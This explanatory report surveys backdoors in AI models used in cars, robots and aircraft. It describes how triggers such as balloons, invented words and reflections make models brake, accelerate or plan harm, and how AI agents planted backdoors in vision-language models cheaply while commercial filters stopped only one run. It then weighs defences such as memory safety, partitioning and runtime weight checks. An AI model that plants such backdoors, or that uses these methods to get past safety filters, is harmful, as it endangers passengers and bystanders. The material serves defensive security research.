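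The edit in Lazarus rewrites several neurons, which changes far more than one bit, so a single Rowhammer flip could not make it. GPUBreach, however, gave an attacker access to everything in the GPU's memory. An attacker with that access could in principle write the same edit into a running model instead of introducing it through the supply chain, although neither research team tested this.

### Vision-language models for under $30

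Designing a backdoor takes expertise, and AI agents can now supply much of it. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) instructed agents running Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 to plant backdoors in five vision-language models. The agents inspected the weights, edited them and designed matching triggers, without training the models. Each successful run cost less than $30 in agent fees, not counting the server.

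Three of the models check images for unsafe content, and the other two read text in pictures and documents. With the trigger present, the three image checkers rated unsafe images as safe 93% to 100% of the time, and the two text readers gave the attacker's chosen answer 78% to 100% of the time. Accuracy on normal images changed by no more than about two percentage points, and the agents edited less than 0.03% of each model's weights.

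The 78% result came from scanned shop receipts. The attack always worked on images whose height was less than 1.5 times their width, but it worked only 55% of the time on much narrower images. This weakness might matter less in a car, because its camera produces frames of a fixed shape.

The trigger is a more serious obstacle to using this attack in a vehicle. Like OneFlip's, it was a very faint pattern that the researchers added to the image file, so a camera might not pick it up if it were on a real object.

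Anthropic's safety filters stopped only one run, in which Mythos 5.2 was editing the smallest model. Filters on commercial agents therefore provide some protection, but these experiments give little reason to rely on them.

The same kind of agent was good at finding the edits. Dabholkar and colleagues gave an auditing agent the weights of each model but no original copy for comparison, no sample images and no permission to run the model. The auditor flagged every backdoored model and no clean ones. However, the main experiments produced only seven backdoored models, and detecting all seven is compatible with a true detection rate of about 65%. The attacking agents were also trying to make the trigger work and preserve normal accuracy, not to hide from an auditor. The result is encouraging for a carmaker that checks the weights it receives, and it agrees with Zeng and colleagues' finding that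 a detector can catch most Lazarus edits.

When editing a model takes fewer resources, more people could make a backdoored one, but they would still need a way to get it into a car.

### From a public model to a vehicle

A language model may pass through several organisations before it reaches a vehicle. Any of them could add a backdoor, or unknowingly weaken or remove an existing one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists possible culprits, including the original developer, a company that fine-tunes the model, someone who compresses it and a compromised distribution service.

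Companies often adapt a base model that somebody else has trained, because training a large model is expensive. Zhan and colleagues give the example of the coding tool Cursor, whose Composer 2 model is based on another company's Kimi K2.5. A firm that builds voice assistants for cars could do the same, and would then inherit any backdoor in the base model, whether the original developer planted it or an outsider poisoned the training text.

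The next step is fine-tuning for the vehicle. The coding experiments suggest that this may remove most of an ordinary backdoor but much less of a strengthened one. In an older experiment closer to driving, Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored classifier of US traffic signs to recognise Swedish signs, and the trigger still lowered its accuracy by 25% on average. Fine-tuning can also introduce a new backdoor if a contractor supplies poisoned examples. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that both poisoned datasets and poisoned model files can let an attacker run code remotely.

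Engineers then usually have to compress the model to fit the vehicle's chip, most often by quantization. This can disrupt a backdoor that depends on precise values, but *TrojanMaxxing* reports mixed results. One image-checking model kept its backdoor fully intact at both 8 and 4 bits per weight. In another model, 4-bit compression removed the backdoor and left normal behaviour almost unchanged. In several other cases, compression disabled the trigger but also ruined the model's normal answers, which a carmaker would notice. Carmakers therefore can't rely on compression to remove a backdoor.

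Compression gives attackers another opportunity. Zeng and colleagues note that the file people download from a public site is often a compressed, fine-tuned or merged version of the original release. A buyer who trusts the original developer may therefore receive a file that an unknown third party has changed.

A supplier may next combine the model with the inference runtime and deliver both to the carmaker. An attacker at this stage could be an outsider. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Microsoft's warning that someone could gain access to the weights through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. Models that a company trains itself are therefore also exposed.

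The last step is the software update that installs the model in the cars. A digital signature lets a car check who approved the file and whether anyone has changed it since. As Zeng and colleagues point out, a signature does not show that the file is safe. If the backdoor was already in the model when the carmaker signed the update, every car would accept the update as genuine.

One altered file could therefore reach an entire fleet. If the trigger were a date, all the cars that received the file could misbehave on the same day. Matsuoka warns that shared backdoors undermine the usual assumption that failures are independent. A carmaker could not protect against the backdoor by adding a second copy of the model, because the copy would have it too.

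None of these studies followed a compromised model through the whole chain, so the chance that a backdoor would survive every step is unknown. The measured survival rates come from different models, so they cannot simply be multiplied. An attacker who enters late in the chain has an easier task because fewer remaining steps can damage the backdoor.

There is also no public evidence that criminals or governments have used Lazarus. Microsoft said it had not seen anyone use the technique in an attack, according to Pogorelec and The Hacker News. This is weak reassurance, because the method had just become public and a backdoor is hard to notice until its trigger appears. Matsuoka reviewed evidence through 5 August 2026 and found no publicly documented attack that began with a dormant backdoor or hidden instruction and ended in coordinated destruction, although researchers had demonstrated the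 separate parts of such an attack.

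## Triggers tested on driving systems and robots

Researchers have tested backdoors in models that choose manoeuvres, read traffic signs or plan a robot's movements. Most tests used simulators or recorded road images, so a successful attack usually meant a wrong answer on a computer. In one experiment a real vehicle drove into cardboard boxes, but the hidden rule was in the vehicle's program rather than a model's weights.

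### Words that change a plan

A household robot can send a request such as "Make coffee" to a large language model on a server and get back a list of steps. Because that model is general-purpose, developers may train a soft prompt for each kind of robot. A soft prompt is a small set of numbers that the robot sends with every request. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) hid a backdoor in the soft prompt without changing the language model.

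The training used the two-part loss described earlier, with equal weight on clean and triggered requests. Adding the invented word "herical" to a request made the planner produce steps for cutting a person's hand in 100% of tests in a simulated home. The planner still had a high task success rate on requests without a trigger word, which suggests that false activations were uncommon. The researchers also had a real mobile robot carry out harmful plans in a controlled laboratory.

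Researchers tested attacks with as many as 20 trigger words. An attacker with several words can switch between them, so no single word keeps turning up before accidents. Using several triggers also makes detectors less effective if they look for one unusually strong link between a word and an output.

Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*, tested language models that read a written description of the traffic and choose a manoeuvre. Their attacker fine-tunes a model for driving, hides a rule in it and publishes it for developers to download. The tests covered GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and PaLM 2, and compared three kinds of trigger:

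| Trigger | What the attacker has to do | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A rare phrase in the model's prompt | Break into the vehicle's software and insert the phrase during the drive | Nearly 100% |
| A particular scene, such as a grey rubbish bin ahead | Arrange the scene on the road | 65% to 90% |
| A phrase in a database that the model consults | Plant entries in advance that the model will look up in a matching scene | Nearly 100% |

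The researchers used a highway simulator, recorded road scenes and a simulated home. The driving models changed lanes wrongly or accelerated towards an obstacle, and the home robot put a knife on a bed.

The rare phrase worked almost every time, but an attacker must already be inside the vehicle's software to insert it. The phrase could still help an intruder who has reached only the infotainment system. If the driving model reads text from there, the phrase might let the intruder influence driving in ways the infotainment system's permissions do not allow. Jiao and colleagues did not test such a break-in.

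The scene trigger is more practical, despite its lower success rate, because it requires no break-in. But real roads contain many similar scenes that could activate it by mistake. To limit this, the researchers also trained the models on scenes that differed slightly from the trigger scene, paired with the correct answers.

### Objects at the roadside

A vision-language model can respond to an object in an image without a written description of the scene. Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) planted object triggers in two general-purpose models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*. They used software to add an object to 3,000 road images and paired each edited image with an answer that recommended sudden braking or acceleration. They trained the models on these pairs and on the unedited images with their normal answers.

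When the researchers left out these clean copies, LLaVA-1.5 recommended the dangerous action for 96% to 100% of ordinary images, which would have made the backdoor obvious at once.

In the best-known result, LLaVA-1.5 recommended sudden acceleration for 92% of 100 real photographs of people holding balloons. The researchers did not connect the model to a car, so it only produced text. They also ran a larger test on 1,000 recorded road images, adding the objects digitally. The table gives the results for sudden acceleration.

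| Trigger | LLaVA-1.5: attack success | LLaVA-1.5: false activations | MiniGPT-4: attack success | MiniGPT-4: false activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 87.6% | 1.6% | 66.8% | 0.0% |
| Balloon | 89.5% | 1.1% | 78.7% | 0.0% |
| Football | 65.2% | 0.5% | 66.4% | 0.2% |
| Rose | 70.1% | 1.8% | 60.7% | 0.3% |
| Fire hydrant | 57.8% | 2.1% | 64.7% | 0.0% |

Ni and colleagues' summary reports a false activation rate of only 0.3% alongside the 92%. In their main results, the rate is 0.3% for the balloon with sudden braking but 1.1% for the balloon with sudden acceleration. At one answer a second, those rates would produce about 11 and 40 false activations an hour, and a test drive would probably reveal either if each answer directly moved the car. MiniGPT-4 responded to the balloon less often but produced no false activations, so an attacker willing to wait might find it more useful.

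The choice of object also affects the risk of accidental activation. A traffic cone was among the most effective triggers, but roadworks on a test route would activate it. A person holding a balloon is rarer, but could still appear by chance.

The balloon, football and cone triggers worked at various distances and positions in the real photographs. The model was more likely to miss them in cluttered scenes, such as one with many bicycles. Retraining LLaVA-1.5 on 3,000 clean road images reduced the football backdoor's success rate to nearly zero.

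### Reflections and graffiti

Some triggers are harder to notice because they look like ordinary features of a street. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, used faint reflections of objects such as cars, bicycles and birds to try to make the model answer late rather than wrongly. They added a reflection to the front camera's view in 10% of the training images and put a long, irrelevant passage before the correct answer for those images.

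The two models were Qwen2-VL, with 2 billion weights, and LLaMA-Adapter, with 7 billion. The attack success rate (the share of triggered images that produced the irrelevant passage) ranged from 0% to 46%, depending on the model, the reflected object and the passage. Poisoning 20% of the images instead of 10% raised LLaMA-Adapter's highest rate from 43% to 71%. The results do not include a false activation rate.

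Reflections worked best in the front camera's view. A model trained on reflections there responded to 43% of reflections in the front view and 37% in the back camera's view, so the attacker would not have to control exactly where the reflection appears. Similar objects could also replace each other, as when a model trained on reflections of bicycles often responded to motorbikes.

The researchers measured the delay in words rather than seconds. When images contained a motorbike reflection, LLaMA-Adapter's average answer grew from 177 to 229 words. If the model wrote 50 words a second, the 52 extra words would take about one second, in which a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 14 metres. Only 28% of these images activated the backdoor, so the delay in those cases was probably much longer than the average. But at the same writing speed, even the normal answer would take three and a half seconds,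 which is too long to wait before braking for a pedestrian. The attack therefore threatens slower decisions, such as choosing a lane, more than emergency braking.

Limiting the length of answers would cap the delay. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of attacks that slow models down, notes that limits enforced outside the model remain effective even when the fault is in its weights. In the reflection attack, however, the useful answer comes after the irrelevant passage, so a strict limit could cut off the answer. The car would also need a safe way to continue without one.

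In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined two triggers in an attack called GLA. One was graffiti that an image generator added to walls in recorded street scenes. The other was a translation of the question into another language, for example from English into Chinese. They poisoned 2.5%, 5% or 10% of the training data for two small models that answer questions about driving. With both triggers present, the models added text of the attacker's choice to their answers.

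| Trigger | Smaller model: attack success | Smaller model: false activations | Larger model: attack success | Larger model: false activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti alone | 30.0% | 0.86% | 11.7% | 2.05% |
| Change of language alone | 85.0% | 0.36% | 95.0% | 0.00% |
| Both | 86.7% | 0.19% | 90.0% | 0.00% |

The figures are averages over the three amounts of poisoned data. The change of language accounted for most of the attack's success, and adding graffiti slightly lowered the success rate on the larger model. GLA is therefore weak evidence that graffiti can control a driving model. A passenger who normally speaks Chinese would also supply the more effective half of the trigger, the change of language, with every request.

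The individual success rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that the researchers used only about 20 triggered questions per test. With so few questions, the difference between 90% and 95% could easily be due to chance. The 0.19% average also seems to come from a single wrong answer.

The backdoor did not noticeably harm normal answers. The backdoored models scored higher than the clean ones on some measures of how closely their wording matched reference answers, and lower on others.

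### Driving conditions as triggers

An attacker can also tie a backdoor to a vehicle's operating conditions. Some adaptive models contain many subnetworks that share weights. A car might use a small, fast subnetwork in clear weather and a larger, more accurate one when it drives slowly through a storm. *VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) showed how to confine a backdoor mostly to one subnetwork.

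Ordinary poisoning cannot confine a backdoor to one subnetwork, because the shared weights spread it to nearly all of them. VillainNet trains the chosen subnetwork to respond to the trigger and the others not to, with a stronger penalty for subnetworks that differ more from the chosen one. Oygenblik and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers, including models that recognise 43 types of German traffic sign. The trigger, a coloured square in the image, caused these models to misread the sign.

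In the chosen subnetwork, the square worked on 75% to 99.6% of traffic-sign images. In the benchmark subnetworks, it worked on at most 17%, and usually on fewer than 5%. Accuracy on normal signs stayed at about 94% to 96%. The paper gives no separate false activation rate for images without the square.

Georgia Tech's announcement *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles* describes an attack well beyond what these experiments tested. The attack activates when a self-driving taxi responds to rain, and it lets criminals threaten to crash the taxi. The researchers did not test a taxi or a model that steers. Rain alone would not have activated their backdoor, because the coloured square also had to be in the image.

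The announcement compares finding the backdoor to finding one needle among 10 quintillion straws, because an adaptive model can have that many subnetworks. But the backdoor leaks into subnetworks similar to the one the attacker chose. If it is detectable in 4 of every 1,000 subnetworks, a tester who picks them at random needs 250 attempts on average. Across the experiments, the average number of attempts needed ranged from 15 to 250, with a mean of 66. Testing therefore takes much more work but is still feasible, and a carmaker could begin with the subnetworks that its cars use.

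*Don't Watch Me* (2022) describes a backdoor in a simulated car that had learned to drive by reinforcement learning. The driver of a nearby car could trigger it by driving in a certain way while in a certain position relative to the backdoored car. The researchers measured how long the backdoored car then took to crash. Some other cars in the simulation drove in a similar way but were not in the required position, so requiring both conditions reduces accidental activations. VillainNet's combination of subnetwork and coloured square does the same.

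### Ten runs with a real vehicle

In *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested a hidden trigger on a real vehicle, a test version of a commercial self-driving vehicle. They could not name its maker because of a confidentiality agreement. They ran the experiment in a closed test zone with no other traffic.

GPT-3.5 turned a request, "Go straight slowly and stop behind the box", into a short program that the vehicle then followed. The model learned to write such programs from 12 examples, six of which the researchers had poisoned. As a result, if a request contained "slowly" or a similar word, the model tended to include a function that the attacker had supplied. The function had a harmless name, but it also searched the camera image for a picture of a dog wearing a helmet and made the vehicle misbehave if it found the picture.

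The researchers first tried this on a JetBot, a small robot car, on an indoor model road, and then on the real vehicle with an A4-sized picture.

| Vehicle and task | Runs with and without the picture | Failures without the picture | Attack success with the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| JetBot, keeping to its lane | 20 each | 20% | 100% |
| JetBot, following another car | 20 each | 25% | 90% |
| JetBot, parking | 20 each | 25% | 95% |
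| Real vehicle, stopping at boxes | 10 each | 0% | 80% |

The JetBot failed fairly often even without the picture, and the attack raised its failure rate by 65 to 80 percentage points. The real vehicle stopped correctly in all ten normal runs and hit the cardboard boxes in eight of the ten runs with the picture. In the other two, its camera system did not detect the picture because of the distance and angle. With only ten runs, the result is compatible with a true collision rate anywhere between about 44% and 97%.

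The attack needs both a trigger word and a picture, so its false activation rate has two parts. In simulated household tasks, 7.5% of the programs that GPT-3.5 wrote for requests without a trigger word still included the malicious function. In tasks for a simulated robot arm, the share was 6.7%. The function in those programs would stay inactive until the picture appeared.

This is strong evidence that an ordinary printed picture can set off a hidden rule in a moving vehicle, but much weaker evidence about backdoors in driving models, because the researchers did not change GPT-3.5's weights and the dangerous behaviour came from conventional code. An attacker who can install such code may also be able to alter the driving software in other ways. The language model does help hide the attack, because the program it generates looks correct. Five Python developers reviewed 20 such programs for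 an image-reasoning task, and none noticed anything suspicious.

### Drones and aircraft

None of these experiments used a drone or an aircraft. Oygenblik and colleagues mention a drone that follows a target as a possible use of adaptive models, but they did not test one. The printed signs that misled simulated drones were a form of prompt injection, which requires no backdoor.

The success rates for cars may not apply to drones. A drone looking for a landing place views objects from above and at changing angles, and a small roadside object may be only a few pixels wide from its altitude. However, a drone has no driver who can take over at once. The airliner flight controls described earlier contain no trained model for a trigger to act on.

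### From a wrong answer to a dangerous manoeuvre

The first obstacle is getting a clear enough image of the trigger early enough. With a camera that spreads 1,920 pixels over a 60-degree view, an A4 sheet, 21 centimetres wide, covers about 38 pixels at 10 metres but only about 10 at 40 metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h crosses the 30 metres between those points in just over two seconds. A sheet standing at an angle looks narrower still. A poster would be easier for the camera to recognise, but also easier for people to notice.

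The driving experiments gave the models their trigger words as text, but a spoken trigger would have to pass through speech recognition, which might replace an invented word such as "herical" with a real one. Ordinary words are more reliable for the attacker. In tests with the JetBot, misspellings of "slowly" still worked 83% of the time on average, and the unfamiliar words "tardily" and "slower" worked 75% and 85% of the time. But passengers often use such words innocently, so it helped the attacker to require a picture as well.

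The software between the model and the car's controls may also block an attack. In the systems Ni and colleagues had in mind, a vision-language model recommends an action and a conventional planner turns it into control signals. A planner that blocks acceleration towards a detected pedestrian would stop the balloon attack, and a separate runtime monitor could too. There are fewer places for such a check when the model produces the motion itself, unless the carmaker adds one.

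Some planning rules could make a backdoor harder to find. For example, a planner might accept a recommendation to accelerate only after five identical answers in a row. If the answers were independent, a trigger that works on 92% of images would pass this test 66% of the time, while false activations, at a rate of 1.1%, would almost never occur five times in a row. Most attacks would still work, but the rule would block the accidental accelerations that might have warned the carmaker. In practice, successive camera images are similar, so triggered and false activations would both tend to repeat, and the gap between them would be smaller.

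In three of its eight collisions, the real vehicle began to warn and brake in the last half second. Hard braking for half a second would slow a car from 30 km/h to about 17 km/h, which could make a collision less severe but would not prevent it.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues cite an average driver reaction time of 2.5 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 35 metres. A driver who is watching the road may correct a gradual drift or a wrong turn, but sudden acceleration towards someone a few metres away leaves no time to intervene. The attacker's choice of action and place can therefore matter as much as how often the attack succeeds.

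## Preventing memory errors and protecting stored weights

Manufacturers can defend against attacks through memory errors by removing the errors from the code, making them harder to exploit, confining an intruder to one part of the system, or protecting the weights directly. Together, these defences make it much harder to plant a backdoor in a model after delivery, but they do not remove one that was already there.

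### Memory-safe languages

If programmers had written the traffic-notice program in a memory-safe language, the notice could not have overwritten the speed limit. Rust is the main alternative to C and C++ for this kind of software. Its compiler, the tool that turns source code into a program, works out which parts of the program may use each piece of memory and when, and rejects code that breaks these rules. Those errors therefore never reach a car, as All About Industries' *Rust in the Vehicle* explains. If a length depends on incoming data, Rust checks it while the program runs. Given the 20-character notice, the program would stop or report an error before writing the 17th character.

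An attacker who can't take over a Rust program may still be able to halt it with bad data, which can be dangerous, so the car needs a safe way to continue without it. Rust lets programmers bypass some checks in marked sections, and it cannot check C or C++ code that a Rust program calls. A Rust driving program that used ExecuTorch, which is largely C++, would still be exposed to ExecuTorch's memory errors. Rust would not have prevented the Jeep attack either, because that attack exploited a missing password and a missing check on new software.

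Some production cars, including the Volvo EX90 and Polestar 3, already contain Rust code, according to All About Industries. Adoption is still low. The software company Perforce surveyed 450 automotive professionals in 2026 and found that Rust use in safety-critical applications had risen from 9% to 11% in a year, according to BriefGlance's *Automotive Software Development Prioritizes Tech Modernization Amidst Economic Headwinds*. If the previous year's sample was about as large, chance alone could explain the rise.

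### Why C and C++ remain

Safety certification requires predictable execution, approved tools and evidence that an auditor can check, as well as safe code, according to Electronic Design's *Rust in Safety-Critical Systems* (2026). The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, has four levels, from ASIL A to the strictest, ASIL D. STMicroelectronics says that a Rust compiler from HighTec is qualified to ASIL D. Library code is further behind. Williams's *Ferrocene 26.02.0 adds automotive core certification* reports that Ferrous Systems, which makes another Rust compiler, gained ASIL B certification for part of Rust's core library in 2026.

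The most detailed account of the obstacles is the Rust project's *What does it take to ship Rust in safety-critical?* (LeVasseur, 2026), which describes interviews with engineers, mostly in the car industry. One, who works on mobile robots, estimated that the compiler now does about 90% of the checking that used to need external tools. But Rust has much less support at the higher safety levels. Engineers often design control software in MATLAB/Simulink, which cannot generate Rust code, and no operating system written in Rust is compatible with AUTOSAR Classic, a common software standard for control units. Because people who agree to talk to the Rust project probably like Rust, their complaints are stronger evidence than their praise.

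Existing code has also been tested for years, and some vehicle products stay in use for 15 to 20 years. LeVasseur expects many teams to add Rust to their C and C++ systems and maintain the boundary between them for years. Electronic Specifier's *Hybrid C/C++ and Rust integration in AUTOSAR classic applications* recommends the same approach, though it also promotes companies that sell the tools for it. The old code that reads Bluetooth or radio messages may therefore stay in C while teams write new features in Rust.

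There is much less evidence about aircraft. An aerospace engineering lead told LeVasseur that companies in the field want control of "every single line of code", which discourages them from using the ready-made libraries that speed up work in Rust. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues found in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that C and C++ were still the most common languages for embedded systems. Neither source measures how much Rust airliners contain.

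### Fuzzing and formal proof

Manufacturers that keep C and C++ code can add length checks and then search for the places they missed. Fuzzing is a low-effort way to do this, and it records the input that caused each crash. But it finds only the errors that its test files reach, so ExecuTorch still had many flaws after its developers fuzzed it.

In formal verification, researchers write a precise specification of what a program should do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code meets it for every possible input. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory. Its 10,000 lines of C have such a proof, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*.

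Proofs depend on assumptions about the hardware, and Rowhammer violates the assumption that memory keeps what a program writes to it. Proofs also currently take too much work to produce for all the software in a vehicle, so engineers have to choose which code to verify. Parsers, the routines that turn incoming data into a form the program can use, are a good choice. *HACMS*, an account by the US military research agency DARPA, attributes a significant share of successful attacks to faulty parsers. The code that loads a model file is also a parser, and most of ExecuTorch's known flaws were in that code.

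### Making an error harder to exploit

Some memory errors will remain, so compilers and operating systems add protections that make them harder to exploit. The main ones are stack canaries, address randomisation and non-executable memory, which stops the processor from running data as code. Mittal, Abhinaya and colleagues (2018) explain in *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* that a program generally keeps the canary just before a function's return address and can check it before using that address. Address randomisation fails if another flaw reveals where the code is.

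These protections slow programs only slightly and are standard on PCs and phones, but they are designed mainly to prevent code execution. In the traffic-notice example, the attacker uses the overflow to change the speed limit without overwriting a canary, running any code or knowing an address. An overflow that changes a neighbouring block of weights could get past all three protections in the same way.

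CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, addresses this problem by adding limits to each pointer, the stored memory address that a program uses to find its data. A pointer to the text field would also record that the field is 16 bytes long, and the processor would block any attempt to use that pointer to write a 17th byte. A hidden tag marks each genuine pointer, and the processor clears the tag if ordinary data overwrites the pointer, so an attacker cannot forge one.

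CHERI needs new processors, and its pointers take up twice as much memory. Engineers can keep most of their C and C++ code but have to recompile it and change some parts. A pointer's limits may also be too wide to stop an overflow. If the pointer covers a whole record that contains both the text and the speed limit, the text can still overwrite the speed limit. CHERI needs an additional defence against code that uses memory after releasing it, and Rowhammer can still change weights because it doesn't write to them through a pointer.

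The NVIDIA GPUs that Guo and colleagues tested lacked canaries and non-executable memory. Defences on the main processor don't replace these protections because, according to Mittal and colleagues, the processor cannot monitor a GPU program after launching it. They cite a tool that detects GPU overflows but can make programs 300 times slower, so a developer could use it for testing but not in a moving car.

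*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes a faster method, which divides a GPU program into segments and compares counts of events, such as instructions and memory reads, with those from a clean run. In controlled laboratory tests on two NVIDIA GPUs, the software version detected up to 100% of attacks, including buffer overflows and Rowhammer, with false alarms as low as 0%. A proposed hardware version would slow programs by 4.6% on average. A model with a few altered weights still performs almost the same operations, so the monitor would probably have to detect the attack as it happens.

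### Containing an intruder

Partitions limit the damage when an attacker takes over a program. A hypervisor, the software that runs several operating systems on one computer, can give each system its own memory and allow only certain messages between them. A gateway similarly restricts messages between separate computers. Both add delay and development work, and both are software that can have memory errors of its own. In one of the real-car tests described earlier, the attackers took over the gateway through a buffer overflow.

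DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tested partitioning on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter. One onboard computer flew the helicopter, while a mission computer handled the camera and communication with the ground. The mission computer originally ran 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux. Professional hackers took over this version within an hour, partly through memory problems in third-party components.

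Engineers then rebuilt the system in stages. They put seL4 underneath the existing software, divided that software into partitions, and rewrote critical parts in Ivory, a memory-safe language. After weighing the effort of rewriting each part against the benefit, they left the camera software on ordinary Linux, which they expected to have flaws. The camera partition could communicate only through a narrow message channel to trusted code. The flight computer kept a commercial operating system that had not been formally verified, since the mission computer shielded it from outside contact.

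| Test | What the attackers had | What they achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Original software, 2013 | Remote access | Enough control to crash or divert the helicopter |
| Rebuilt software | Six weeks and all the code and design documents | No break-in |
| Rebuilt software, attack from inside | Full administrator rights in the camera partition | Nothing outside that partition |
| Rebuilt software in flight, with pilots on board | Malicious camera software and an infected USB device | Some subsystems compromised, but no effect on safe flight |

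In the flight tests, one attack used the camera software to try to reroute the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace. Another used an infected USB device to try to spread from the data-logging software and disable the camera. Both failed, and the pilots noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

This is unusually strong evidence, because the test used a real aircraft and the attackers had more help than a real intruder would normally get. But it doesn't prove that the helicopter can't be hacked. DARPA writes that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera partition. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* is more careful and says the tools did not yet provide an overall proof of system security. The proofs covered seL4 and parts of the system's configuration, but the argument connecting them to the security of the whole helicopter was still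 informal.

Cofer and colleagues also assumed that any command from an authorised user was legitimate, so an attacker who stole that user's identity could still crash the helicopter. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap for older drones by combining seL4 partitions with a runtime monitor to resist an attacker who controls both the ground station and part of the drone's software.

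For AI models, the main limitation is that the camera partition protected the rest of the system from the camera software but didn't protect the camera software itself. An attacker inside the partition could still send false data to the trusted code, which had to check that data before using it. If a neural network ran in the partition, the attacker could change its weights or outputs. The helicopter could fly safely without trusting its camera, but a car that detects pedestrians by camera depends on the partition's outputs.

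### What a signature covers

Before any program uses the weights, the car can check that the manufacturer approved them. The manufacturer calculates a fingerprint of the weights file, a short number that depends on every bit, and signs it with a secret key. The car recalculates the fingerprint and uses the matching public key to check the signature. Secure boot applies the same check each time the computer starts. Code in permanent memory checks the next program before running it, that program checks the one after it, and a later program can check the weights file in the same way.

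This check detects changes to the weights made after signing, but not earlier ones. Suppose the fingerprint of the classifier with the weights 2 and −1 is three times the first weight plus seven times the second, which gives 6 − 7 = −1. If someone changes the first weight to 0.9 after signing, the car calculates 2.7 − 7 = −4.3 and rejects the file. If a supplier makes the same change before delivery, however, the carmaker signs −4.3. The car then calculates the same number and accepts the file, because the check only compares fingerprints and doesn't test how the classifier treats a stop sign.

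Real fingerprints use functions such as SHA-256, which make it practically impossible to construct a different file with the same fingerprint. An attacker would therefore try to bypass the check, such as by stealing a signing key or installing an older signed version with a known flaw. Testers of one car found cryptographic keys that let them insert their own code into a software update.

A signature check at start-up can't detect later changes to the copy of the weights in working memory. Read-only storage has the same limitation, because the inference runtime usually copies the weights out of it before using them. The operating system can mark that copy as read-only, which stops an ordinary overflow from changing it. But an intruder with administrator rights can remove the mark, and Rowhammer bypasses it.

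### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory can repair some of these later changes. A simple version would store each bit three times and use the majority value. If a 1 is stored as 111 and one copy flips, giving 011, the majority is still 1. If two copies flip, giving 001, the memory wrongly changes the bit to 0 without warning.

NVIDIA's workstation GPUs use a more efficient code, which adds one byte to each 16-byte group of data, or 6.25%. It corrects one flipped bit per group and detects two, but three or more can lead to a wrong correction. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a Rowhammer attack exceeded these limits. With error correction off, the researchers sampled part of the memory on four GPU models and found 387 groups with two flipped bits and two groups with three.

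Lin and colleagues used double bit flips to gain administrator rights on an RTX A6000 with error correction on. The GPU detects two flips and shuts down its programs to prevent harm, but the shutdown came about 10 milliseconds after the detection. In that time, the attackers' program could use the corrupted data.

Error correction is also not always on. In the earlier GPUBreach study, Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that left it off by default, and they cite a slowdown of up to 10% as a reason. OSG reports that after GPUThor, NVIDIA advised users to combine error correction with an IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of main memory a GPU can reach. NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of the main computer. Lin and colleagues assumed an IOMMU was on in their attack, so its settings may matter as much as whether it is on.

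### Checking the weights while the model runs

The most direct defence is to recalculate the fingerprint after the weights are in working memory. In *BridgeHammer*, Wang, Roy and Fei (2026) timed this check on a desktop PC whose main processor and built-in GPU share memory, as they do on many embedded chips. They first used Rowhammer from the main processor to plant backdoors in models that ran on the GPU, with an average attack success rate of 88.9%. They then added a SHA-256 check just before the model's first use, which took 2.42 milliseconds for a model of 262 kibibytes (KiB) and 206 milliseconds for one of 24.3 mebibytes (MiB).

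A 206-millisecond delay hardly matters when a car starts, but a camera model that handles 30 frames a second has only 33 milliseconds per frame, so it couldn't repeat the whole check each time. Checking only at startup would miss a bit that an attacker flips a minute later. A compromise is to check part of the weights with each frame. At the measured speed, one millisecond of checking per frame would cover the larger model about every seven seconds. A backdoor could still work within those seven seconds, but it would be unlikely to last a whole drive.

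A simpler calculation can check all the weights every time the model uses them. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) divides the weights into groups, adds up each group and stores a two-bit signature that shows roughly where the sum lies. For example, the weights 5, −3, 10 and 20 add up to 32. Flipping the most significant bit of the first weight changes it from 5 to −123 and the sum to −96, which changes the signature. The researchers simulated the method's overhead on an eight-core processor and compared it with that of a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a standard method for finding data errors.

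| Model | Time without checking | Added by RADAR | Added by CRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 66.3 ms | 3.5 ms (5.3%) | 17.9 ms (27%) |
| ResNet-18 | 3.268 s | 0.060 s (1.8%) | 0.317 s (9.7%) |

RADAR detected about 96% of the flipped bits in ResNet-18, then set every weight in each affected group to zero. An attack with ten flips reduced accuracy from 69.8% to 0.2%, and this repair restored it to about 61%. Reloading a clean copy of the weights would be safer for a car that could briefly operate without the model.

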